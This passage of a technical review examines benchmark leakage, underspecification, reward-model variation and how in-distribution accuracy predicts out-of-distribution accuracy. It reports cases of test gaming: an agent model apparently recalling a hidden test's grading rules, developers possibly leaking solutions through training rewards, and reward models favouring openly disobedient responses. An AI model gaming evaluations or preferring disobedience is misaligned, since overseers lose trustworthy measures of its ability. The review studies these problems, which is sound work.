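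Other studies found larger differences between models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on questions in their original wording and reworded to refer to things indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Qwen3-235B fell from 83.3% to 68.7%, while GPT-4o rose from 58.8% to 59.4%. Qwen3's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 24.5 to 9.3 points, so the original scores poorly predicted the size of the drop.

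Altering a benchmark's questions can also change how models rank. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, tested seven small models on eight tasks, with 20 altered versions of each question. On the original questions for one task, a smaller Qwen model beat the one with 7 billion weights, and a Gemma model with 1 billion weights beat the one with 4 billion. On the altered questions, the larger model led in both cases.

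Newer models lose points on altered coding tasks too. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated this test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi stayed ahead, but two models are too few to say much about rankings. The altered tasks may also be harder than the originals, since nobody matched their difficulty as carefully as for GSM1k.

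All these copies keep roughly the same mix of questions as the original, but a user's own mix may be quite different. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) kept the questions of four benchmarks unchanged but weighted them differently in the average. Scores shifted by up to 10%, and models moved by up to five places in rankings of at most 14 models. Rankings that hold on close copies are therefore weak evidence of how models rank for uses that emphasize other kinds of question.

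### How leaked test items would look

Suppose we plot each model's score on a new copy of a benchmark against its score on the original. Memorizing leaked items raises a model's score on the original but not on the copy, so the model's point shifts right, below the line of clean models.

If a model can solve a share p of new items, and a share q of the original items leaked and it answers all of those correctly, its original score is

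q + (1 − q)p

If half of a benchmark's items leaked into a model's training data, and the model answers all of those correctly but only 70% of new items, it would score 85% on the benchmark. It would beat a model that saw none of the items and scores 80% on both the benchmark and a newly written copy, but it would trail that model by 10 points on the copy.

Leakage is much harder to detect if it affects every model equally. If 20% of the original benchmark's items leaked to all of them, models that solve 50%, 70% and 90% of new items would score 60%, 76% and 92% on the original. Plotting accuracy on the new items against accuracy on the original gives a line with a slope of exactly 1.25, and the models are ranked correctly. The plot would look the same if there were no leakage and the new items were harder, which is why Recht and colleagues could not rule out overfitting shared by all their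 image models.

Xiao and Cheng examined what happens when only some models have seen the answers, using published results for versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on benchmark items. When they ranked the models on paraphrased GSM8K questions instead of the originals, one of these fine-tuned models fell 17 places and another fell 10. A model fine-tuned only on GSM8K's legitimate training examples did not fall. In a simulation, leakage noticeably changed the overall ranking only once it gave half of the models an advantage of about 16 points. Among the public models, 95% of the estimated advantages were below 3.5 points.

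The amount of leaked text poorly predicts how far leakage will move a model's point. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could reproduce 80.1% of GSM8K's test items with their answers. The published scores imply that the model correctly answered about 92% of the items it could reproduce and about 86% of the rest. Some of the rest may also have leaked, even though the model didn't reproduce them word for word, so measuring how much of its score comes from memory would require testing it on new problems.

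Zhang and colleagues similarly found only a modest rank correlation, 0.36, between the probability a model gave to GSM8K's text and its drop on GSM1k. One of the models with the largest drops gave the text a fairly low probability. The researchers suggest that that model's developers may have passed on information about the solutions through its training reward system, even if the problems never appeared in the data. Developers can also cause a drop by choosing the version of a model that scores best on the benchmark.

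Agents can pick up information about a test other than its questions and answers, such as its grading rules. On Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks with hidden tests, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for grading rules that appeared in a model's reasoning but not in its instructions. It found possible cases in 14.3% of tasks for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and 1.6% for the earlier Kimi-K3. In one task, which was to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach, the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions. The model gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, although the task didn't mention them.

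Some leaks do not show up in the plot because they also raise the score on the copy. Some of the Llama 2 models in the analysis by Xiao and Cheng had trained on the paraphrased questions instead of the originals. This could not be detected by comparing scores on the originals and the paraphrases, only by testing the models on newly generated questions. Training on many similar problems can raise scores even on new questions, as when Olmo 3 improved on the half of MuSR it had not seen. The model's point could then stay on the line, although the improvement might not extend to other kinds of reasoning.

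## When in-distribution accuracy leaves out-of-distribution accuracy open, or lowers it

Choosing a model by its ID accuracy can lead to poor OOD accuracy, even if the score has no sampling error and no test items have leaked. Models with the same ID accuracy may differ widely in OOD accuracy, and the models with the best ID accuracy sometimes do worse OOD than models with lower ID accuracy.

### Two causes and five patterns

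D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out ID data. The training data and the ID score don't determine which of these models training returns, and the models can behave very differently on OOD data.

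They contrast this with a conflict between ID accuracy and the behaviour people want. In one example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a classifier came to rely on the marks. The doctors may have known things the photograph doesn't show, so a classifier needs the marks to reach the best possible ID accuracy. But the marks don't help with a patient whom no doctor has examined yet. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) call such cases misspecification, where the solution with the best ID accuracy does not have the best OOD accuracy.

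Repeating the training with only the random seed changed helps to distinguish misspecification from underspecification. Every run should end up with the same defect if the problem is misspecification, while the defects can differ between runs if it is underspecification.

Teney and colleagues list five patterns that can appear when researchers plot models' OOD accuracy against their ID accuracy.

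| Pattern | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift |
| Vertical line (similar ID accuracy, varied OOD accuracy) | Underspecification |
| No clear trend | Underspecification on a harder task, where ID accuracy varies too |
| Horizontal line at low OOD accuracy | Shift so severe that nothing useful carries over |
| Falling line | Misspecification |

*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, the large comparison from 2022, had found every pattern except the falling line.

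A small example shows how a falling line can arise. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a model can use two features. The sound feature gives the right answer on 80% of inputs everywhere. The spurious feature gives the right answer on 90% of ID inputs but only 30% of OOD inputs. If a model follows the spurious feature on a random share p of inputs and the sound feature on the rest, its accuracies in percent are

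ID accuracy = 80 + 10p

OOD accuracy = 80 − 50p

| Share p | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 55% |
| 1 | 90% | 30% |

If the two features make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 26% of ID inputs. The spurious feature is right in most of these cases (18% of all ID inputs), so always following it gives the highest ID accuracy. Each point of ID accuracy gained this way lowers OOD accuracy by five points, and more training data from the same distribution wouldn't help.

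If the spurious feature were instead right on 80% of ID inputs, this would be a case of underspecification. Every model would have 80% ID accuracy whatever its p, while OOD accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The points would form a vertical line.

The same two features can also produce a rising line. A weak model that follows the sound feature on a share s of inputs and guesses on the rest scores (50 + 30s)% on both distributions. In a collection with many weak models, the line could therefore rise and turn down only among the strongest models.

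### Language models with the same score

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the added last layer and in the order of the training examples. McCoy and colleagues tested all 100 models on new MNLI examples and on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts.

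One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies a second sentence whenever it contains all the words in the second. A model using this shortcut would wrongly conclude that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor". The table shows accuracy on MNLI and on four kinds of HANS example where this shortcut fails. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on HANS.

| Test | Example of a wrong inference | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
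|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | "The senators mentioned the artist", so "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", so "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", so "The presidents saw the tourists" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
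| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers", so "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The MNLI test has 9,815 examples, so the 95% margin on a single score is about 0.7 points either way. All 100 scores fall within a range narrower than that interval, so a developer has very little basis for choosing among the models. That choice could change accuracy on the swapped sentences by up to 66 points.

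The passive sentences show a different kind of failure. Every run got nearly all of them wrong, as one would expect if the shortcut raises MNLI accuracy. But no run avoided the error, so we don't know whether avoiding it would have lowered the MNLI score.

On MNLI, pairs of models gave the same answer to 93.1% of examples on average, and all 100 models were right on 6,526 examples and wrong on 526. In Mania and Sra's theory, the accuracies of models with such similar errors stay close to a line only if the shift doesn't make the cases on which the models disagree much more common, but the shift to HANS does make them much more common.

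ID accuracy can still separate stronger pretrained models from weaker ones. In *Generalization in NLI* (2021), fine-tuned BERT-large averaged 85.9% on MNLI and 72.0% on HANS as a whole, compared with 90.3% and 80.0% for RoBERTa-large. So OOD accuracy can rise with ID accuracy across different models, even when copies of one model have similar ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the copies would vary even more if the pretraining were also repeated. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) repeated it for reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. Reward models score a language model's responses by how likely people are to prefer them. They pretrained a T5 model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. ID accuracy barely varied. For the largest models, accuracy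 on preferences between summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

They then used each reward model to pick the best of several responses. The winners scored clearly lower on reward models from other pretraining runs than on reward models from the same run as the one that picked them. Given 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining picked different winners more than half the time. Random choices would differ 94% of the time, and several of the 16 may be about equally good, so this figure alone isn't alarming. It is more worrying that, as reinforcement learning trained a language model to score highly on one reward model, the reward models' rankings of its responses agreed less and less.

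Combining five reward models helped, especially when their pretraining differed, but all five shared some errors. For example, language models trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

The variation remains even when models share all their pretrained weights. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten small scoring layers on one frozen Gemma model with the same preference data, and the layers gave different rewards to identical responses. The rewards differed by more than a constant offset, although layers with different scales could still rank the responses in the same order.

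### What test loss leaves open

The models that McCoy and colleagues compared had similar accuracy. Language models can also have almost the same loss on all ID text and behave differently elsewhere, as Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, argue. If p(x) is the true probability of a text x and q(x) is the model's, the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

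Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

A text with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to this sum, so two models can both have the lowest possible loss and continue such a text in completely different ways.

To test this, Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb", which obey two rules:

- The string has as many a's as b's.
- No a comes after a b.

They then gave the models eight-letter prompts that already broke the rule about order. No continuation can repair that, but a model can still make the numbers of a's and b's equal, for example by continuing the shorter prompt "abbb" with "aa". The researchers call this rule extrapolation.

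They compared ordinary training with two versions that added examples of broken prompts. The added examples continued these prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's in one version and unequal numbers in the other.

| Training | Loss on valid strings | Broken prompts completed with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With equal examples | 0.0199 | 83% |
| With unequal examples | 0.0223 | 0% |

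The differences in loss are not much larger than the variation between runs. The two special versions trained on text that the ordinary models never saw, so they show only that such models are possible. The ordinary runs are better evidence about normal practice, and their success rate ranged from 33.9% to 62.9% over 20 random seeds.

Hardly any real prompt has a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect. Suppose a certain kind of question accounts for one token in a billion. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 1% instead of 99%, its loss on that token is 4.6 higher, but its average loss rises by only 0.0000000046, which is too small for any test to detect. Reizinger and colleagues proved a similar result for in-context learning. In the theoretical setting they studied, for every model that can learn in context, there is another that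 can't and whose loss is arbitrarily close.

The proof constructs the near-twin by hand, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. Reizinger and colleagues attribute what models do in such cases to inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others. These biases could also be why models with the same pretraining data stayed close to shared loss curves in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments.

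*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with five architectures and six artificial languages. No architecture was best at everything. In one language, every string starts with *b* and contains an even number of *a*'s. The OOD prompts start with *a* to test whether the model still makes the number of *a*'s even. The table includes the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time.

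| Architecture | Test loss | Even number of a's, ID | Even number of a's, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.276 | 93% | 86% |
| Mamba | 0.274 | 63% | 59% |
| Transformer | 0.277 | 39% | 45% |

The three architectures have almost equal losses, but their order by accuracy on the rule is the same ID and OOD. Using a more specific ID test instead of loss would therefore have given the right ranking. The transformer's results varied enormously over its five runs, so its average is only a rough estimate.

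### A falling line on real data

Teney and colleagues looked for a negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on the tumour images where Miller and colleagues had found only a weak correlation. They took ten neural networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds, froze all but the last layer of each, and retrained that layer from ten random starting points for one to ten epochs. This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 classifiers.

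They also wanted classifiers that ordinary training might not find. They therefore repeated the retraining with 24 copies of the last layer side by side and a penalty for similarity:

total loss = classification loss + 10 × diversity loss

The diversity loss compares the gradients of each pair of copies on every training image. A copy's gradient measures how strongly its answer responds to each feature, so the loss pushes the copies to rely on different features.

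Among the ordinary classifiers built on any one network, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. Their ID accuracies differed so little that this trend is sometimes visible only in enlarged plots. The classifiers trained with the penalty covered a much wider range of ID accuracy, which made the pattern obvious. Their OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell, much as in the two-feature example.

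Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because they sampled too narrow a set of models. When they plotted only the ordinary classifiers from the tenth epoch, pooling all ten networks, the falling lines disappeared and a vertical line remained. Testing many architectures doesn't solve the problem, because different architectures often learn similar solutions, and discarding models with lower ID accuracy makes it worse. Teney and colleagues criticise a benchmark study that tuned every model for ID accuracy, so that all scored 98% to 99%, and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.

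Teney and colleagues also found text data on which OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose. WildTime-arXiv contains abstracts of scientific papers to be sorted into 172 categories, and its ID examples come from an earlier period than its OOD examples. They fine-tuned BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with five common training methods and ten random seeds, and tested it after every epoch. The epoch with the best ID accuracy was typically not the one with the best OOD accuracy, and methods that did better ID tended to do worse OOD. One possible reason is that a model gains ID accuracy by learning which categories were popular in the earlier period.

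On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, they measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst. The trade-off was clear when they fine-tuned the whole model but minimal when they trained only its last layer.

These results show that falling lines occur in real data, but there are good reasons to doubt that they are common:

- Most of the outlying tumour classifiers came from a diversity penalty that developers seldom use.
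- Teney and colleagues themselves write that such severe shifts "might be rare", and that it is hard to estimate how often inverse correlations occur.
- The relation was mostly positive for hospital readmissions and for yearbook portraits, although the portraits showed a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

Ordinary training was enough to produce a trade-off on the text datasets, so the point about the penalty doesn't apply to them. Even there, the finding matters most to developers, who decide how long to train and which method to use. Someone choosing between released models usually sees only one checkpoint from each training run.

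Even when OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises across one set of models, other models can do better on both. The best published models for the tumour images use extra knowledge about the task, and they have higher ID and OOD accuracy than all of Teney and colleagues' classifiers.

### Wrong labels in the training data

Mislabelled training examples can also make out-of-distribution accuracy fall as in-distribution accuracy rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied models that fit every training example, including those with wrong labels. Features relevant to the task can't account for a wrong label, so a model has to memorise it using irrelevant features, called nuisance features.

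Suppose a linear classifier answers "yes" if an example's score is positive, and the sound feature contributes 2 to the score of a typical "yes" example. After memorising some wrong labels, the classifier also has a weight of 0.05 on each of 100 nuisance features. In-distribution, these features vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so together they typically change the score by 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, and the answer stays "yes". If a shift moves every nuisance feature by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score, together they lower the score by 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the answer becomes "no".

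Random variation in the nuisance features largely cancels out, but when a shift moves every feature against its weight, the effects add up. Sanyal and colleagues proved more generally that the probability of a wrong answer grows with the number of nuisance features the classifier uses and with how directly the shift opposes their weights.

A larger training set can lower OOD accuracy when some labels are wrong, because at the same error rate it contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with one sound feature and 299 nuisance features, more data always raised ID accuracy. It also raised OOD accuracy when the labels were clean, but lowered it when 20% were wrong.

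Sanyal and colleagues also trained more than 400 networks on the satellite images that Miller and colleagues had used, but altered the dataset so that an image's region of the world helped to predict its label.

| Training labels | Fit to the training set | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy | Imperfect, for example because training stopped early | Positive but weaker |

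The spurious link between region and label therefore reversed the relation only when the networks also memorised wrong labels. Developers can clean the labels or stop training earlier, so this result is easier to act on than a falling line caused by spurious features alone.

It is unclear how much this matters for language models. The researchers tested only images and simulated data, and they applied label noise to the satellite images with probability 0.5, which is extreme. A milder version of the effect seems most likely when models are fine-tuned for many epochs on labels from crowd workers. McCoy and colleagues note that some of the MNLI examples that all 100 of their models got wrong are arguably mislabeled.

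### When the right answer depends on what people want

In all these cases, researchers could say which answer was right on the new data. It is harder to say how a model should behave in situations its training examples didn't cover.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, fine-tuned reward models to choose which of two responses follows an instruction better, and tested them on 69 distribution shifts. Some shifts were just large changes of subject, and the models often generalized well across them. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on Python problems chose correctly on 84% of questions about US history.

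Other shifts tested for particular misunderstandings. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and exam questions, the same model preferred openly disobedient responses if the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. It also preferred accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones. Larger models did better when the subject changed but not, on average, on these tests for misunderstandings.

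Clymer and colleagues conclude that the model hadn't learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction. It seemed to favour responses that resemble ordinary internet text, which in the training examples were usually also the ones that followed the instruction. On the test examples, it picked the response to which the pretrained model assigns higher probability 70% of the time, and the correct response only 66% of the time.

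This is underspecification, because both solutions fit the training data. But here the labels on the new data also depend on what the developer wants. Clymer and colleagues were testing obedience, so when an instruction asked for a wrong answer, they labeled that answer correct. A developer who wanted the model to always prefer the truth would label the other response correct. With two responses to choose from, swapping the labels changes an accuracy of a% to (100 − a)%.

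| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy if truth is the goal | OOD accuracy if obedience is the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 85% | 70% | 30% |
| C | 90% | 80% | 20% |

In this invented example, the same choices by the same models give a line that rises when scored by one goal and falls when scored by the other. On the probit scale, swapping the labels reverses the sign of the slope. No amount of ID data can show which line is relevant if the two goals agree on every ID example.

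Clymer and colleagues also compared tuning methods on 15 difficult shifts. LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, had the highest average ID accuracy, at 94%. Mass mean shift, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good responses from bad ones, had 86%. Yet mass mean shift improved OOD results by 12% of what the model was capable of, compared with 4% for LoRA. The comparison was somewhat unfair to LoRA, because the researchers chose these shifts partly because they were hard for standard fine-tuning. On the changes of subject, the two methods tied at 7%.

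OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested how far training on descriptions of good behaviour carries over. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, one on the same number of documents about AI systems that behave badly, and one on neither. All three then had the same training in reasoning, with no safety training.

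On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked as expected, with the one trained on good behaviour first. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook. In most tests of chat behaviour, the versions trained on good and on bad behaviour scored about the same, and on one test the version trained on bad behaviour did better. Averaged over agentic tasks, the three versions did not differ significantly.

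OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and different or additional documents might have had a wider effect. Still, how the versions ranked on the questions closest to their training didn't predict how they ranked on the tasks that matter more in use. All three also scored similarly on science questions and programming problems. A trend across models of very different ability may mostly reflect that ability, so it is of little help in predicting how equally capable models will behave.

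Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model used for training has to be right in the worst case as well as on average, because the language model can learn to produce whatever responses the reward model wrongly rewards. Even if a reward model is right on 99% of a fixed set of OOD responses, training can steer the language model towards the other 1%.

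## One out-of-distribution score or many

Most studies of accuracy-on-the-line reduce a model's OOD results to one average. That average can rise with ID accuracy even if accuracy falls on a large group of OOD items. Suppose 70% of the items in an OOD test are of a common kind and 30% are of a rarer kind. If a model with higher ID accuracy scores 10 points higher than another model on the common items and 10 points lower on the rarer ones, its average OOD accuracy is still 4 points higher.

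| Model | ID accuracy | Common kind | Rarer kind | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 50% | 67.5% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 40% | 75% |

The averages lie on a rising line, and model C, which has the highest, is the best choice for a user whose questions have the same mix as the test. But if 80% of a user's questions were of the rarer kind, model A would get 60% of all that user's questions right and model C only 50%. With these accuracies, the averages would still rise as long as the rarer kind made up less than 60% of the test.

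### Searching for items on which better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in real datasets. They did not start from known groups, such as regions or hospitals. Instead they wrote a search procedure, OODSelect, which works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same ID data. Record each model's ID accuracy and which OOD items it gets right.
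2. Choose the size of the subset, S.
3. Give every OOD item a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights in small steps to make this sum as low as possible:

   correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the weighted items + λ(S − total weight)²

4. Keep the selected items and measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ controls how strongly it does so. The researchers used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and 20% for the final measurement.

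For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

| OOD data | Models | Correlation on all items | Subset, as a share of all items | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
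| CivilComments | 710 | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photos from another collection (VLCS) | 4,200 | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photos, another camera | 2,980 | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 2,804 | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

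For the chest X-rays, the models judged whether an image shows any abnormality. They trained on four collections, and the OOD test was 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. The paper's main figure gives a correlation of 0.86 on all of these and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The appendix, which the table follows, gives −0.46 for a subset of that size, with a standard error of 0.14. It also gives −0.83 for 50,000 X-rays, so the falling trend doesn't depend on which value for 55,000 is right.

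The only text dataset is CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The models were fine-tuned versions of BERT, GPT-2 and others like them, all small and old by current standards. The trend falls steeply on a subset of 25,000 of the 52,823 comments. The next size the researchers report is 50,000, where the correlation is back to 0.98, so the largest subset with a falling trend could contain more than half of the comments.

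Salaudeen and colleagues say that rank correlation doesn't change their conclusions, which is true for most of the datasets. For hospital 5 and the sketches, however, the rank correlation on the selected subset is positive. Models with higher ID accuracy still tended to rank higher there, so these two results give little reason to choose a different model. Rank correlations were also lower than ordinary correlations on the full OOD sets, falling between 0.48 and 0.67 for four of the seven. That is a much weaker basis for choosing a model than ordinary correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 suggest.

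### Would any search find such a subset?

One objection is that a program searching tens of thousands of items for a negative correlation is bound to find one. If models made mistakes at random, the better models would by chance miss some items more often than the worse models, and accuracy on a subset of those items would fall as models got better.

Testing on separate models answers this version of the objection. If the trend came from chance mistakes by one group of models, it would disappear when measured on another group. The trend also persisted, in weaker form, when the researchers used different architectures for the search and the test, such as ResNets for one and vision transformers for the other. They add that a suitable subset need not exist. If better models did better on every kind of item, no selection could produce a falling trend. For the sketches, the search found a falling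 trend only in a small subset.

They also compared OODSelect with simpler ways of choosing items:

- Random subsets usually had a strong positive correlation, like the full set.
- Subsets of the items that most models got wrong usually had a correlation near zero when they were small, because nearly every model failed on them. For the 5,000 most misclassified X-rays it was −0.40, compared with −0.98 for the 5,000 that OODSelect chose.
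- Subsets of the images least similar to the ID images, as measured by CLIP, often had a positive correlation. Distance from the training data therefore didn't identify the items on which better models do worse.

These checks show that the subsets reflect real regularities in the models' mistakes, but not that accuracy falls on most of the selected items. Suppose a strong model's accuracy is 20 points lower than a weak model's on 30% of the items, the same on 50% and 60 points higher on 20%. Its average accuracy is 6 points higher overall, but 7.5 points lower on the first two groups, which make up 80% of the test. Likewise, a subset with 77% of the X-rays could contain many on which better models do no worse. The correlation can also be near −1 when the line falls only slightly.

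Spurious features, which help ID but not OOD, could explain the falling trends. Wrong labels could also explain them, because swapping the labels in a binary task turns a rising line into a falling one, and separate test models would show the same trend. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the near-zero correlations for the most misclassified items count against label noise, but wrong labels could produce the −0.40 correlation for X-rays. The X-ray collections also differ in their labelling guidelines, so some images might have received a different label in another collection.

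Knowing what the selected items have in common would help. In the wildlife photos, the selected bobcats tended to be partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the others were often centred and in daylight. The X-ray subset is harder to characterise. A category of pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. With so many images, the difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't give a hospital a clear group of patients to check.

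The falling trends also depended on how the models were trained. When the researchers tested vision-language models zero-shot, ID accuracy correlated positively with accuracy on the selected subsets, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against concluding that these models are robust, because the models' training distribution included either both sets or neither. For the same reason, we can infer little from the CivilComments result about chatbots that haven't been fine-tuned on those comments.

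One version of the paper's abstract says that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of combining different kinds of items, while Salaudeen and colleagues write in the conference proceedings that it "can be" one. The experiments support the weaker wording. They show that a strong average trend can coexist with a falling trend on a large part of the same data, but a program chose that part for its falling trend, and a user's own data may not resemble it.

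### Are benchmarks that show the line poor tests?

If a rising average can coexist with such failures, researchers who want to study spurious features may be using the wrong tests, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derived conditions under which a distribution shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and showed that accuracy-on-the-line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited still show the line.

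Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses a classifier for collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many of the training images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the classifier learned to look for the tube. It could therefore miss patients who had not yet been treated. If the OOD images came from another hospital but also showed patients after treatment, the classifier could still rely on the tube and would pass the test.

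If the spurious feature in the earlier two-feature example were right on 88% of OOD inputs instead of 30%, a model that followed it on a share p of inputs would have an OOD accuracy of (80 + 8p)%. The models that rely on it most would then be the most accurate on both tests. The line slopes downward only if the shift makes the spurious feature less accurate than the sound one, which is right on 80% of inputs. A shift can therefore be large in other respects without exposing the models that rely on the spurious feature.

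This could help explain why special training methods for robustness rarely beat ordinary training on standard benchmarks. A method that makes models ignore a spurious feature can't gain much on a test where that feature still predicts the label. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break these associations.

Their argument concerns what a benchmark can test, and doesn't make the line any less useful for prediction. If a hospital's future patients resemble those in a benchmark that shows the line, ID accuracy is a good guide for that hospital. Counting only datasets without the line as proper tests also risks circular reasoning, because ID accuracy will then look like a poor guide on every accepted dataset. Researchers couldn't use those datasets to estimate how often ID accuracy is a poor guide in practice. BOSS has the same limitation because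 its creators favoured difficult shifts.

An objection from the opposite direction is that a feature that keeps working across many realistic datasets is arguably not spurious. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues attribute this view to the large 2022 comparison of OOD measures. They reply that an association between gender and occupation, for example, may be common in both the training and the test data. A model that uses it would have good average accuracy but make more mistakes about people who don't fit the pattern. Both sides can be right, because they judge the feature by different groups of people.

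### Does success on one OOD test carry over to another?

Using several OOD tests instead of one would solve little if a model that did well on one of them usually did well on the rest. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* tested whether that is so for language models. Its raw material was accuracy at successive checkpoints of a fine-tuning run. Accuracies on two OOD tests are likely to rise together during a run just because the model is learning the task, so the researchers used a partial correlation, which removes the part that ID accuracy predicts:

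1. At each checkpoint, measure accuracy on the ID test and on each OOD test.
2. For each OOD test, fit a curve that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual accuracy. The remainder, or residual, is the checkpoint's effective robustness on that test.
4. Calculate the correlation between the residuals on two OOD tests.

The table gives an invented example with two OOD tests, X and Y.

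| ID accuracy | X, predicted | X, actual | Y, predicted | Y, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 57% | 50% | 48% |
| 70% | 60% | 58% | 55% | 57% |
| 80% | 65% | 63% | 60% | 62% |
| 90% | 70% | 72% | 65% | 63% |

The actual accuracies on X and Y have a correlation of 0.77. But whenever a checkpoint does better than predicted on X, it does worse than predicted on Y, so the partial correlation is −1.

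The researchers fine-tuned eight models from the OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM families. Each model trained on up to 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether one sentence follows from another. The other seven datasets were OOD tests, and three of them (HANS, ANLI and PAWS) were adversarial.

The partial correlations showed no consistent pattern. The next table gives them for two ordinary test sets, SciTail (based on science exams) and RTE.

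| Model | Fine-tuned on MNLI | Fine-tuned on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| OLMo2 7B | −0.93 | 0.53 |
| OLMo2 13B | −0.74 | 0.59 |
| OLMo2 32B | 0.61 | 0.31 |

For OLMo2 7B, changing the fine-tuning data alone turned a strong negative relation into a positive one. An unexpectedly good result on SciTail therefore gave no reliable indication of whether a checkpoint would also do unexpectedly well on RTE.

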